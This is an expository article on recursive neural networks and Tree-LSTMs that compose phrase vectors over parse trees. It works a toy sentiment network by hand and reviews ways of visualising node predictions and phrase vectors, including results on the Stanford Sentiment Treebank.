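# Visualising how recursive neural networks compose representations over trees

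## What a recursive neural network computes and what can be drawn

A recursive neural network applies one learned function at every node of a tree, from the leaves to the root. In work on language, the tree is usually the parse tree of a sentence. The network starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and combines these into a vector for each phrase, and finally into one for the whole sentence. Researchers have used recursive neural networks to parse sentences, classify their sentiment and judge how close two sentences are in meaning. In his 2019 Stanford lecture *Tree Recursive Neural Networks, Constituency Parsing, and Sentiment*, Manning adds uses outside language, including labelling the regions of a photograph and analysing particle jets in physics.

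Recursive neural networks are unusually easy to draw because, unlike in most neural networks, each intermediate result corresponds to a particular part of the input, a phrase such as "not good". A picture can show the phrase's vector, or a number computed from it, next to the phrase. Whether the picture explains the network's output is harder to establish, and depends first on which of the network's numbers it shows.

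### The tree and the composition function

A parse tree records how the words of a sentence group into phrases. For "the film is not good", a parser might return ((the film) (is (not good))). The words are the leaves of the tree. Each pair of brackets is an inner node covering the phrase inside it, and the outermost pair is the root, which covers the whole sentence. In a binary tree every inner node has two children, so a tree over N words has N − 1 inner nodes. Parsers often return nodes with three or more children. A standard conversion splits these into nested pairs, which can create nodes over groups of words that linguists would not call phrases.

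The composition function is the learned function that turns the children's vectors into the parent's vector. In its simplest form it is

```
p = tanh(W_L x + W_R y + b)
```

where x is the vector of the left child and y that of the right child. W_L and W_R are matrices of weights, b is a vector of biases, and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes each entry into the range between −1 and 1. Le and Zuidema (2015), in *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Long Short Term Memory*, work this function through a three-word tree. The network first computes a vector for the lower node from its two words. It then puts that vector in the place of x at the root, with the third word as y. A longer sentence only means more steps of the same kind, with the same weights each time.

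For this to work, the parent's vector must have the same length as a child's, so that the output of one step can be the input of the next. Liu, Xu and Song (2025), in *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that words and phrases then lie in the same space, so a single plot can show both. Some networks use different lengths for words and phrases. Le and Zuidema's own sentiment model has word vectors of 100 numbers and phrase vectors of 50, with a separate set of weights for the leaves, so a plot of its phrases has no natural place for its words.

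The last component, the readout, turns a node vector into a prediction. For sentiment, it is usually a softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities. A model can apply the readout to the root alone or to every node.

### A toy network worked by hand

A network with two numbers per vector is small enough to compute on paper. The one below uses values set by hand for illustration, not learned through training, so its numbers are not evidence about real networks.

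```
W_L = [[0,  2],      W_R = [[ 1,  1],      b = (1, 3)
       [0, −2]]             [−1, −1]]

not  = (0,  1)       good = (1,  0.5)
very = (0, −1)       bad  = (1, −0.5)

score: s = p₁ + p₂ − 1
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two entries of a node vector, and a positive score means positive sentiment. On its own, "good" scores 1 + 0.5 − 1 = +0.5, and "bad" scores −0.5.

For "not good", the left child is "not" and the right child is "good":

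```
W_L x = (2, −2)
W_R y = (1.5, −1.5)
sum with b = (2 + 1.5 + 1, −2 − 1.5 + 3) = (4.5, −0.5)
p = tanh(4.5, −0.5) ≈ (1.00, −0.46)
s ≈ 1.00 − 0.46 − 1 = −0.46
```

The score has changed sign. For "not (not good)", the vector just computed becomes the right child and "not" is again the left child:

```
W_L x = (2, −2)
W_R y ≈ (0.54, −0.54)
sum with b ≈ (3.54, 0.46)
p ≈ (1.00, 0.43)
s ≈ +0.43
```

The same weights have turned a positive phrase negative and a negative phrase positive. The remaining combinations of the four words behave in a similar way:

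| Phrase | Node vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1.00, 0.50) | +0.50 |
| bad | (1.00, −0.50) | −0.50 |
| not good | (1.00, −0.46) | −0.46 |
| not bad | (1.00, 0.46) | +0.46 |
| very good | (0.46, 1.00) | +0.46 |
| very bad | (−0.46, 1.00) | −0.46 |
| not (not good) | (1.00, 0.43) | +0.43 |

In the toy network, "very" preserves the sign of the word after it but does not strengthen the sentiment. The scores for "not" and "very" alone, 0 and −2, are meaningless because the hand-set readout only makes sense for words and phrases that carry sentiment.

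Both word order and grouping affect the result. "Good not" scores about +0.76, while "not good" scores −0.46, because W_L and W_R differ. Grouping "not not good" as ((not not) good) instead of (not (not good)) raises the score from about +0.43 to +0.89.

### Training: backpropagation through structure

A real network learns its weights from labelled examples. Goller and Kuchler (1996), in *Learning task-dependent distributed representations by backpropagation through structure*, introduced the training method that these networks still use. They trained on logical terms, with tasks ranging from detecting a certain subterm to checking whether a term satisfies a unification pattern. They stress that the method tunes the representations exclusively to the task. This also applies to sentences, and it limits what node vectors can show. Training on sentiment, for example, creates no pressure to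 give different vectors to two phrases that differ in topic but agree in sentiment.

The method is ordinary backpropagation, the repeated use of the chain rule from calculus, adapted to a tree. The network first computes all node vectors from the leaves up and compares its predictions with the labels. The error then travels from the root down. At a node with vector p, let e be the error that arrives from the parent, plus the error of the node's own prediction if the node has a label. Then

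```
δ = e ⊙ (1 − p²)
error for the left child  = W_Lᵀ δ
error for the right child = W_Rᵀ δ
```

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, ᵀ transposes a matrix, and 1 − p² is the slope of tanh at that node. Each node also contributes δxᵀ to the derivative for W_L and δyᵀ to the derivative for W_R. Since every node shares the same two matrices, the contributions add up over the tree. *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (2013) describes the same summing for word vectors when a word occurs more than once in a tree.

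When the toy network processes "not (not good)", the lower-left entry of W_R, which is −1, acts once at the inner node and once at the root. If it rises by a small amount ε at the root only, the score of the whole phrase rises by about 0.81ε. If it rises at the inner node only, the vector for "not good" becomes more positive, the outer "not" reverses the change, and the score falls by about 0.64ε. Summing the two effects gives a derivative of about +0.18 for the shared weight. A training step can therefore be small even where two nodes each depend strongly on a weight, because their contributions to the derivative have opposite signs and largely cancel.

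The slope 1 − p² also tends to shrink errors on their way down a deep tree, because it never exceeds 1 and is close to 0 wherever an entry of p is near 1 or −1. Le and Zuidema give this vanishing gradient as one reason for changing the composition function. Their other reason is that information from a leaf can become obscured when the leaf is many steps from the root.

### Two stronger composition functions

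The basic function adds W_L x and W_R y before applying the tanh. The toy network still handles negation by using the flat ends of the tanh curve, so Manning's lecture slightly overstates the problem when it describes a lack of real interaction between the input words. But this is an awkward way to let one word change the effect of another. An earlier solution, the matrix-vector network, gave every word a matrix as well as a vector, so that "very" could act on "good" as an operator, but it required a very large number of parameters.

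Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, introduced the recursive neural tensor network (RNTN), which needs fewer parameters and lets the two children multiply each other directly. Write z for the left child's vector followed by the right child's, so that z has 2d entries when each child has d. With the bias included, entry k of the parent is

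```
p_k = tanh( zᵀ V[k] z + (W_L x + W_R y + b)_k )
```

Each V[k] is a 2d × 2d matrix, and the d matrices together form the tensor V. The term zᵀ V[k] z is a weighted sum of the products of all pairs of entries in z, including pairs with one entry from x and one from y. If every V[k] is zero, the function reduces to the basic one.

For the toy words, suppose that V[2] contains a single weight of −2 on the product x₂y₂. With "not" on the left (x₂ = 1), "good" contributes −2 × 1 × 0.5 = −1 to the second entry of the parent, and "bad" contributes +1. With "very" on the left (x₂ = −1), both signs are reversed. A single weight now lets the left word set the sign of the right word's contribution, which the basic network could do only through the shape of the tanh curve. However, the tensor adds many weights. It has 4d³ of them for vectors of d numbers, which is 32 when d = 2 and 62,500 when d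 = 25.

The Tree-LSTM attacks the problem of depth. It adapts the long short-term memory (LSTM), a design for sequences that carries a memory cell forward from step to step, and gives each node of the tree its own memory cell. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, define a version for binary trees. Only the leaves take in words. At an inner node whose children have vectors h₁ and h₂ and memory cells c₁ and c₂, the equations are

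```
i  = σ(A₁ h₁ + A₂ h₂ + b_i)          input gate
f₁ = σ(F₁₁ h₁ + F₁₂ h₂ + b_f)        forget gate, left child
f₂ = σ(F₂₁ h₁ + F₂₂ h₂ + b_f)        forget gate, right child
o  = σ(O₁ h₁ + O₂ h₂ + b_o)          output gate
u  = tanh(U₁ h₁ + U₂ h₂ + b_u)       candidate content

c  = i ⊙ u + f₁ ⊙ c₁ + f₂ ⊙ c₂       memory cell
h  = o ⊙ tanh(c)                     node vector
```

The letters A, F, O and U with subscripts are weight matrices, and σ is the logistic function, which returns values between 0 and 1. The candidate u is almost the same as the basic composition function. The parent's memory is new, and is a sum in which the forget gates scale each child's memory separately. Suppose that one entry of memory is 0.8 in the left child and −0.5 in the right, that the forget gates there are 0.1 and 0.9, and that the new content i ⊙ u is 0.2. The parent's memory is then 0.2 + 0.08 − 0.45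 = −0.17, which keeps little of the left child's memory and most of the right's. Where a forget gate stays near 1 from node to node, a word's contribution can pass up through many levels with little loss, and the error can pass back down the same path.

The node vector h shows only part of what is in the memory cell. If an output gate is near 0, the matching entry of h is also near 0 whatever the cell contains, and that content may reappear in h higher in the tree. A picture of h alone can therefore suggest that the network has lost information that is still in the memory cell.

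Le and Zuidema independently developed a version of the cell that gives each child its own input gate and forget gate, so a child can contribute to the parent without its memory being carried further up the tree. Tai and colleagues also define a Child-Sum Tree-LSTM, which adds up the children's vectors before computing most of the gates. It suits dependency trees, in which each word is a child of the word it modifies and a node can have any number of children.

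### Labels at every node, or only at the root

Much of the work on drawing these networks uses one dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Socher and colleagues began with 10,662 excerpts from film reviews on the Rotten Tomatoes website, removed 57 in foreign languages and parsed the rest. Because some excerpts contained more than one sentence, this produced 11,855 binary trees, with 215,154 distinct phrases. Three people on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk, rated each phrase with a slider from very negative to very positive, and the team recorded the ratings on a scale from 1 to 25. Most later studies group the ratings into five classes, or drop the neutral ones and distinguish only positive from negative.

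The raters saw phrases in random batches of ten, so a label in the treebank records how a reader judged the phrase without the rest of the sentence. In "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny", the raters judged "Dark" neutral, "disturbing" negative and the whole sentence positive. They rated most short phrases neutral, while the ratings of whole sentences cluster around a positive and a negative peak. The raters also disagreed a good deal, with an average variance of 9.7, or a standard deviation of about three points on the 25-point scale.

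With such a dataset, training can use an error at every node and not just at the root. Socher and colleagues trained three networks both ways and measured accuracy on positive against negative:

| Network | Sentence labels only | Labels at all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recursive network | 78.2% | 82.4% |
| Matrix-vector network | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| RNTN | 79.8% | 85.4% |

They attribute the gain to composition, arguing that data with labels only on whole sentences doesn't show how the parts interact. The figures are consistent with this. The tensor network, which has the most flexible interaction between children, gains most from the phrase labels and has no advantage over the matrix-vector network without them. But labelling every node also provides many times more labels, including sentiment ratings for single words. Manning notes in his lecture that the treebank helped all the models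 he compares. One of these, a naive Bayes classifier over pairs of neighbouring words, doesn't use a tree, so some of the gain probably has nothing to do with composition.

The two kinds of training differ by a few points of accuracy, but the difference matters more for visualisation. When every node has a label, training fits the readout to the inner nodes, so its prediction at "not good" can be compared with a human rating. When only the root has a label, the inner node vectors only have to be useful further up the tree. One can still colour the tree with the readout's predictions for them, but training did not make those predictions meaningful.

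Tai and colleagues' Tree-LSTM reached 50.6% accuracy on the five-class version of the treebank, compared with 45.7% for the RNTN. An ordinary LSTM reached 45.8%, and a bidirectional LSTM with about the same number of weights reached 49.1%. All three LSTM models scored between 86.7% and 86.9% when classifying sentences only as positive or negative. Adjusting the word vectors during training raised the Tree-LSTM's five-class accuracy by nearly four points, more than its lead over the bidirectional LSTM. Manning's lecture gives different figures for the same models (50.9% for the Tree-LSTM and 46.4% for the ordinary LSTM), so gaps of about a point deserve little weight.

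### Recursive, recurrent and "recursive" again

A recurrent neural network takes a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward, so it needs no parser. Unlike those of a recursive network, its intermediate vectors don't always stand for phrases. After the third word of "the film is not good", it has a vector for "the film is", which is not a phrase, and it never has a vector for "not good" apart from the words before it. Manning adds that the final state of a recurrent network often captures too much of the last words. The two kinds of network are closely related mathematically, since a sequence is a tree that never branches, and on such a tree the Tree-LSTM equations reduce to those of the standard LSTM.

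The names are often confused. Le and Zuidema abbreviate recursive networks as RNN, but Liu and colleagues use RNN to cover both recursive and recurrent networks, so the abbreviation is best avoided. Tai and colleagues write TreeRNN for the recursive kind. *Detecting Speculative Language in Biomedical Texts using Recurrent Neural Tensor Networks* (2026) has "recurrent" in its title but describes the recursive network of Socher and colleagues. The "recursive" reasoning models of 2025 are different from both kinds. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) proposed in *Less is More* for puzzles such as Sudoku, loops a single two-layer network over a latent state and a draft answer, without a parse tree.

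In language processing, transformers have largely displaced tree networks. A transformer relates all the words of a text to one another through learned attention weights and needs no parse, which makes it far easier to train on very large amounts of text. People still build tree networks, but as a specialist tool. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) combines a Tree-LSTM with a hypernetwork (a network that produces weights for another network) to learn general sentence vectors without task labels. The study of speculative language trains an RNTN on biomedical sentences and takes its node labels from cue words already marked in the corpus, so it needs no human raters to label the nodes. *Alpha Discovery via Grammar-Guided Learning and Search* (2026) uses Tree-LSTMs in a grammar-guided search.

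*Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) keeps a cell inspired by the binary Tree-LSTM but replaces the parse tree with a balanced tree, chosen because a computer can process it in parallel. A drawing of the balanced tree loses its main appeal, because a node halfway up may cover the end of one phrase and the start of the next.

### What can be drawn

The quantities in the equations above are what a picture has to work with. Each suits a different question.

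| What to draw | Question it answers | In the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Node predictions | Which label does the readout assign to each phrase, and where does it change on the way up? | −0.46 at "not good", +0.43 at "not (not good)" |
| Node vectors | Which phrases end up close together? | "not good" at (1.00, −0.46), next to "bad" at (1.00, −0.50) |
| Weights | Which parent does the composition function produce for any pair of children? | The ten numbers in W_L, W_R and b |
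| Gates | How much of each child's memory does the parent keep? | None, because the toy network has no memory cells |
| Derivatives | Which words or phrases would change the output most if their vectors moved slightly? | About −0.81 for either entry of the "not good" vector inside "not (not good)" |

All of this fits on a page for the toy network, but not for a trained one. The average sentence in the treebank has about 19 words, which makes 37 nodes, and Tai and colleagues' sentiment model has 150 numbers in each node vector. One such sentence yields 5,550 numbers in the node vectors and another 5,400 in the forget gates, while the composition function has 316,800 weights. These are too many numbers to read directly, so every picture of a trained network first reduces them, and the reduction can mislead as easily as the drawing. Node predictions need the least further reduction because the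 readout has already turned each vector into a single label.

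## Colouring the tree with the network's prediction at each node

A coloured tree shows the readout's prediction at every node, not just at the root. Making one takes four steps:

1. Run the network from the leaves to the root and keep every node vector.
2. Apply the readout to each vector.
3. Colour each node by the result, for example red for negative, grey for neutral and blue for positive.
4. Look for nodes whose colour differs from a child's. At these nodes, combining two phrases changed the prediction.

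For "not very good", the toy network gives

```
not very good       −0.43   negative
├── not                     (no colour)
└── very good       +0.46   positive
    ├── very                (no colour)
    └── good        +0.50   positive
```

Adding "very" lowers the score by 0.04 and doesn't change the colour. Adding "not" lowers it by 0.89, so the sentiment changes only at the root. The words "not" and "very" stay uncoloured because their scores are meaningless.

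A trained readout usually returns five probabilities instead of one score. The simplest choice is to colour the node by its most probable class. In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) multiplied the probabilities by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and added up the results. This score reveals shifts that are too small to change the class. However, a node gets 0.5 both when it is certainly neutral and when its probability is split evenly between very negative and very positive, so it helps to print the highest probability as well.

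Socher and colleagues print several trees that their tensor network (RNTN) coloured correctly. One has a "but" in the middle, and its upper part looks like this:

```
both clauses together                                 positive
├── There are slow and repetitive parts, but          negative
│   ├── There are slow and repetitive parts,          negative
│   └── but                                           neutral
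└── it has just enough spice to keep it interesting   positive
```

The prediction for the whole sentence matches the prediction for the clause after "but". The parser's binary tree attaches "but" to the first clause, and the colour does not change there. It changes one node higher, where the second clause joins. A colour change therefore shows where the prediction changed, which need not be next to the word that caused the change.

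### How often the colours are right

Socher and colleagues trained a single readout on all nodes and scored its predictions both at every node of the test trees and at the roots alone. Their baselines included a naive Bayes classifier over word pairs and a model that averages word vectors and so ignores word order.

| Model | Five classes, all nodes | Five classes, root | Two classes, all nodes |
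|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes over word pairs | 71.0% | 41.9% | 82.7% |
| Averaged word vectors | 73.3% | 32.7% | 85.1% |
| Basic recursive network | 79.0% | 43.2% | 86.1% |
| Matrix-vector network | 78.7% | 44.4% | 86.8% |
| RNTN | 80.7% | 45.7% | 87.6% |

The RNTN's 80.7% accuracy is an average over all nodes, and its colours are less reliable at the root. The test set has 82,600 nodes but only 2,210 roots, and because the trees are binary, about half of the nodes are single words. Most short phrases are neutral and fairly easy to label. At the root, where the network has to combine the whole sentence, the RNTN is wrong more often than right. The averaging model does well over all nodes but is the least accurate model at the root, so accuracy over all nodes is a poor measure of composition.

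Accurate node colours also do not require a tree network. *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?* (2015) compared tree models with sequence models on the same treebank. The tree models did slightly better than one-directional sequence models at the root, but brought no significant improvement at the phrase level.

### The tests on "but" and on negation

Socher and colleagues ran three further tests of whether the network handles particular constructions. The first used 131 test sentences of the form "X but Y" in which X and Y differ in sentiment. A model passed only if it correctly classified X, Y and the lowest node covering both "but" and Y.

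The second test used 21 positive sentences and their negations, and measured how often a model's prediction changed from positive to negative. The third used negative sentences and their negations. Saying that a film was not terrible does not mean it was good, so a model passed if negation raised its non-negative activation, even if the sentence did not become positive.

| Model | "X but Y" | Negated positive | Negated negative |
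|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes over word pairs | 27% | 19.0% | 27.3% |
| Basic recursive network | 36% | 33.3% | 45.5% |
| Matrix-vector network | 37% | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| RNTN | 41% | 71.4% | 81.8% |

The RNTN scores highest on every set, but the sets are small. It beats the basic network by about seven sentences on the "but" set, and it gets most of that set wrong. It gets 15 of 21 negated positive sentences right, while the matrix-vector network gets 11. The paper does not give the size of the third set, though the percentages reported for it match 3, 5, 6 and 9 out of 11. Manning's slides report 72% for the RNTN on "X but Y", far above the paper's figure, and do not explain the difference.

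The average change in positive activation when a sentence gains a negation is more convincing evidence. For positive sentences, it fell by 0.57 in the RNTN and by between 0.16 and 0.50 in the other three models. For negative sentences, it rose by 0.35 in the RNTN and changed by no more than 0.01 in the others. A model that treats "not" as just another negative word would lower the activation of positive sentences but fail to raise that of negative ones, which is close to what every model except the RNTN does.

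A single coloured tree cannot show how well a network handles negation. The basic network reversed 7 of the 21 positive sentences, so a report could show any of those seven trees and leave out the failures. Averaging the change in prediction over all the pairs includes them. Comparing each sentence with its own negation also rules out most other explanations for the colour, such as a strongly worded noun elsewhere in the sentence. Comparing the network with rival models shows how much of the effect is easy to achieve. An average can still hide a few large shifts among many small ones, so the number of successful pairs should appear beside it.

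Zhu and colleagues tested the RNTN on a larger set of 416 phrases from the treebank's test sentences, each beginning with a negation word such as "not", "never" or "didn't". They compared it with simple rules that predict the negated phrase's rating from the human rating of the phrase after the negation, whereas the RNTN used only the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule that reverses the rating was off by 0.148 on average from the human rating of the negated phrase. The best rule, which shifts the rating by an amount that depends on the negation word and on whether the phrase is positive or negative, was off by 0.139, and the RNTN was off by 0.110, about half the width of one of the five classes.

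Some of that lead could come from memorisation. When Zhu and colleagues let the best rule look up negated phrases that had occurred in training, its error fell to 0.122, closing more than half of the gap. One should therefore check whether the training data contained "not very good" before reading much into a node that colours it correctly. The RNTN's errors also grew steadily with the depth of the negated phrase.

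The human ratings in this study also indicate the correct colours. Phrases with the same rating before negation often had very different ratings after it, so people do not simply reverse the rating's sign. A tree that turns from red to grey at "not dull" may be more accurate than one that turns blue.

### When training labelled only the root

All these results come from readouts trained at every node, but many networks are trained only on a label for the whole sentence. Phrase labels are expensive, and *Learning Latent Trees with Stochastic Perturbations and Differentiable Dynamic Programming* (2019) points out that models that choose their own tree can't, by definition, use them even when they exist. The human labels belong to the parser's phrases, which may differ from the model's.

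The readout can still colour the inner nodes of such a network, although it was not trained on them. A phrase's vector depends only on the words and the subtree below it, so "not good" has the same vector inside a long sentence as it would have alone. Applying the root's readout to that vector therefore treats "not good" as a complete sentence, and few training sentences are two words long. The readout may work on a 15-word clause, which resembles the sentences it was trained on, but there is little reason to trust it on short phrases and single words.

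This can go wrong in the toy network, where the readout gives "very" a score of −2. A complete colouring of "very good" would therefore paint "very" deep red, wrongly suggesting that "good" has to outweigh a strongly negative word. The negative score is a side effect of the −1 in the vector for "very", which only matters through W_L, where it helps to preserve the sign of the next word.

High accuracy at the root does not rule this out. In *Long Short-Term Memory Over Tree Structures*, Zhu, Sobhani and Guo (2015) compared the RNTN with their own version of the Tree-LSTM under three kinds of training. The table gives five-class accuracy at the root.

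| Labels used in training | RNTN | Tree-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes | 45.7% | 48.0% |
| Root and single words | 34.9% | 44.1% |
| Root only | 29.1% | 43.5% |

They suggest that the RNTN's tensor may have too many weights to learn well without labels at the inner nodes. The Tree-LSTM's coloured tree is more likely to mislead, because the RNTN's low accuracy would discourage most people from drawing its tree, while the Tree-LSTM loses only 4.5 points and appears to work well. But they measured the root-only networks only at the root, and a network can get the root right even when the readout misclassifies its inner vectors.

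If human phrase labels exist, a simple check is to compute the accuracy of the colours at each node height, meaning the longest path from the node down to a word. This accuracy should be compared with that of always answering "neutral", because otherwise a readout that colours the whole lower tree grey would look excellent.

Where the colours do no better than the baseline, the problem could be in the readout or the vectors. To find out which, one can freeze the network, train a separate readout on the node vectors from that height, and test it on new sentences. If it does much better than the root's readout, the vectors contain the sentiment in a form that the root's readout misses, and the separate readout should supply the colours at that height. If it does no better, those nodes are best left blank. A successful separate readout shows only that the sentiment can be recovered from the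 vector; the parent node may not use it.

Without phrase labels, one can ask people to rate a sample of phrases out of context, as the treebank's raters did. Retraining with labels at every node is more thorough, but the result is no longer the network whose root-only behaviour the picture was meant to explain. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) reports that training BERT, a transformer, on the treebank's phrases raised its accuracy from 53.0% to 55.1%. On a separate set of difficult sentences, BERT improved on negation and on strengthened or weakened sentiment, but got worse on irony. Phrase labels thus seem to help even a network that does not compose over a tree learn something about composition.

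### Summarising a coloured tree in numbers

Nobody can inspect thousands of coloured trees, so it is useful to have a number for how much the colours change within each one. Bhathena, Willis and Dass (2020), in *Evaluating Compositionality of Sentence Representation Models*, propose two. Write ℓ for a node's label, from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). Then

```
tree impurity  =  | ℓ_root − average of ℓ over all nodes |

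switching at an inner node  =  | ℓ_node − (ℓ_left + ℓ_right) / 2 |

weighted node switching  =  average over inner nodes of
                            (weight × switching at the node)
```

The weight is larger for nodes closer to the root. Bhathena and colleagues do not give the formula for it, so scores from two implementations may not be comparable.

If the labels in "not very good" are 2 for "not" and "very", 3 for "good" and "very good", and 1 for the whole phrase, the average label is 2.2 and the impurity is 1.2. Switching is 0.5 at "very good" and 1.5 at the root. If the weight is the node's height, the weighted average is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5) / 2 = 1.75.

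In long sentences, impurity mostly measures how extreme the root is, because most nodes are neutral and their average stays near 2. One of the paper's examples, a long sentence about the film *The Pinochet Case*, has a root label of 4 and an impurity of 1.95. Its weighted node switching is only 0.37, because few of its nodes differ much from their children. Bhathena and colleagues prefer the switching score because of this weakness in impurity.

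But that score has a problem too. Its highest value in their data, 2.5, belongs to the two-word sentence "Cool ?". They take this as a success, arguing that the question mark completely changes the tone. The sentence has an impurity of 0.33, which is possible with whole-number labels on three nodes only if the root lies half a class from the average of its children. Switching at the only inner node is therefore 0.5, and the weighting multiplies it by five. Comparing scores for short and long sentences requires checking how much of the difference comes from the weights.

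Bhathena and colleagues computed both measures from human labels to estimate how much a sentence's meaning depends on composition. They then used weighted node switching to evaluate general sentence encoders. An encoder built on averaged word vectors scored as the most compositional of the four they tested, well ahead of BERT. They called BERT's result surprising and asked for more investigation, and the result is a reason to doubt weighted node switching as a test of encoders. A more modest use is to compare the score computed from the human labels with the score computed from the network's predictions on the same trees. If the network's score is consistently lower, its predictions change too little as it moves up the tree.

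*SentiBERT* (2020), which presents a transformer-based sentiment model, uses an unweighted count of switches, with one switch for each child whose sentiment differs from its parent's. "Not very good" has three switches, one at "very good" and two at the root. Sentences in the test set have up to 23. Grouping the test phrases by how many of their own children differ from them shows where models differ. When both children differed, SentiBERT's accuracy was about 7 points higher than that of a Tree-LSTM built on BERT. Reporting accuracy separately for phrases with no, one and two switches takes little extra work, and it shows how a model performs on the few nodes where composition matters, which have little effect on overall accuracy because most nodes are easy.

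### What the colours leave out

A coloured tree shows what the network predicts at each node, but not how it combined that node's children. In another of Socher and colleagues' trees, for "I didn't like a single minute of this film", the RNTN labels every word neutral. It also labels "didn't" and "like a single minute of this film" neutral, but labels their combination negative. Whatever made the parent negative was in the two children's vectors, but their predicted classes don't show it. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) similarly criticises sentiment-labelled trees in general for giving the polarity of each phrase without explicitly explaining how it was composed.

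Even a clear change from blue to red can have several causes. If "good" is positive and "not good" is negative, the network may have reversed the sentiment of "good", subtracted a fixed amount from it, or ignored it and predicted the same negative score for anything after "not". All three produce the same colours. Replacing "good" with "bad" distinguishes them. Reversal makes "not bad" positive, subtraction makes it more negative than "bad", and ignoring the second word gives it the same score as "not good". The toy network gives "not bad" a score of +0.46, so it reverses the sentiment.

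## Plotting phrase vectors

The colours in a tree show one label per node. Plotting the node vectors can show more, such as how two phrases differ when the readout labels both of them neutral. Four displays are common:

| Display | What it keeps | What it loses or distorts | What to report | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Every number in each vector | Relations between dimensions, and how much each one matters to the output | Colour scale, order of the dimensions, rule for choosing phrases | Comparing a few phrases that differ by one word |
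| Nearest-neighbour list | Exact distances between the full vectors | Everything beyond the nearest few phrases | Distance measure, pool of phrases, the distances themselves | Finding out which phrases a network treats as similar |
| PCA | Straight lines, midpoints and the directions of greatest variation | All other directions, so distant vectors can overlap | Vectors used to fit the axes, share of variation on each axis | Seeing the layout of a single tree |
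| t-SNE | Which vectors are close neighbours | Distances between groups, and the size and density of each group | Perplexity, starting positions, random seed, number of steps | Looking for groups among hundreds of phrases or more |

With a Tree-LSTM, the caption should also state whether the plot shows the node vector h or the memory cell c.

### Distance and the readout

Similar vectors do not always have similar meanings, though all four displays make it easy to assume that they do. In the toy network, "not good" and "not bad" have opposite scores but lie only 0.92 apart. "Very bad" has the same score as "not good" but lies 2.07 from it, farther than any other phrase in the toy table.

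The readout, s = p₁ + p₂ − 1, depends only on the sum of the two entries. Going from "not good" to "very bad" lowers the first entry by 1.46 and raises the second by 1.46, so the score doesn't change. Going from "not good" to "not bad" raises only the second entry, by 0.92, so the score rises by the same amount.

With 150 numbers per vector and five classes, a trained softmax readout responds to at most four independent directions. The other 146 don't affect its output, but they may still affect vectors higher in the tree. In the toy network, "not good" and "very bad" have different effects when they are the left child, but the same effect when they are the right child, because W_R, like the readout, uses only the sum.

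### Heat maps of single dimensions

A heat map has one row per phrase and one column per dimension, and colours each cell by its value. To study negation, one can place "good" directly above "not good", do the same for several other pairs, and look for columns that change the same way in every pair. All rows need the same colour scale, centred on zero. A row of differences under each pair makes small changes easier to see.

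In the toy network, adding "not" to "good" moves the second entry from 0.50 to −0.46 and leaves the first at 1.00. Adding "not" to "bad" moves the second entry from −0.50 to 0.46. "Very good" and "very bad" both have 1.00 in the second entry and differ only in the first, so a heat map limited to phrases with "not" would wrongly suggest that the second entry stores the sentiment.

The best-known heat maps of this kind come from Li, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. This much-cited paper is about recurrent networks, not recursive ones. It uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but turns the phrase at each node into a plain sequence of words and feeds it to a basic recurrent network, an LSTM or a bidirectional LSTM. Li and colleagues chose these models because they were the most widely used at the time and because sequences are more straightforward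 to visualise. Their methods carry over to trees, but their findings may not. (The paper also maps derivatives, which help to trace which words drive the output.)

Their vectors have 60 dimensions. When they added "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" to a phrase, the values in a few dimensions became stronger. The pattern for negation was less clear, though some dimensions changed sign consistently. They concluded that certain dimensions mark negation and quantification in a "surprisingly localist" way.

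Such dimensions can arise by chance. If "not" reversed each entry's sign at random with a probability of one half, about 7 or 8 of the 60 entries would change sign in all three pairs. To guard against this, one can pick out the dimensions with one set of phrases and test them on another. The colours are also arbitrary. In a tanh network, one can reverse the sign of the same entry in every vector and adjust the weights to match without changing any prediction, so two equally good networks can have red and blue swapped in that dimension.

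Li and colleagues also used heat maps to show how an LSTM's state changed over two sentences of opposite sentiment, each with two clauses joined by "though". Each column showed the state after one more word, and a separate row showed the difference between the two sentences. Most entries stayed near zero, and the sentences differed in only a few. The difference shrank at the last words, "interesting" and "boring". Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the clauses compete and the stronger one dominates, rather than the first clause setting the sentiment of both. For a recursive network, the columns could show the nodes on the path from a word to the root.

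### Nearest-neighbour lists

A neighbour list shows the few phrases in a large pool whose vectors are closest to that of a chosen phrase. This avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot. However, every phrase has a nearest neighbour, even if nothing in the pool resembles it, so the list should include the distances. As with coloured trees, a random sample of phrases is safer than hand-picked examples.

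Socher, Manning and Ng (2010), in *Learning Continuous Phrase Representations and Syntactic Parsing with Recursive Neural Networks*, listed nearest neighbours for a network they had trained to parse newspaper sentences. In one of the more impressive lists, the nearest neighbours of "Hess declined to comment" are three sentences about other companies declining to comment, followed by "Coastal wouldn't disclose the terms", which expresses a similar idea in different words.

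Other lists are much less convincing. The third neighbour of "Fujisawa gained 22 to 2,222" is "Paris loved her at first sight", ahead of a sentence about rising profits. The neighbours of "We were lucky" are "It was chaotic", "We were wrong", "People had died" and "They still are". The paper describes this group as suggesting that something bad has happened to a group of people, which hardly fits "We were lucky". Grammar is a simpler explanation, since all five are very short statements with similar structures and the network learned its vectors for parsing.

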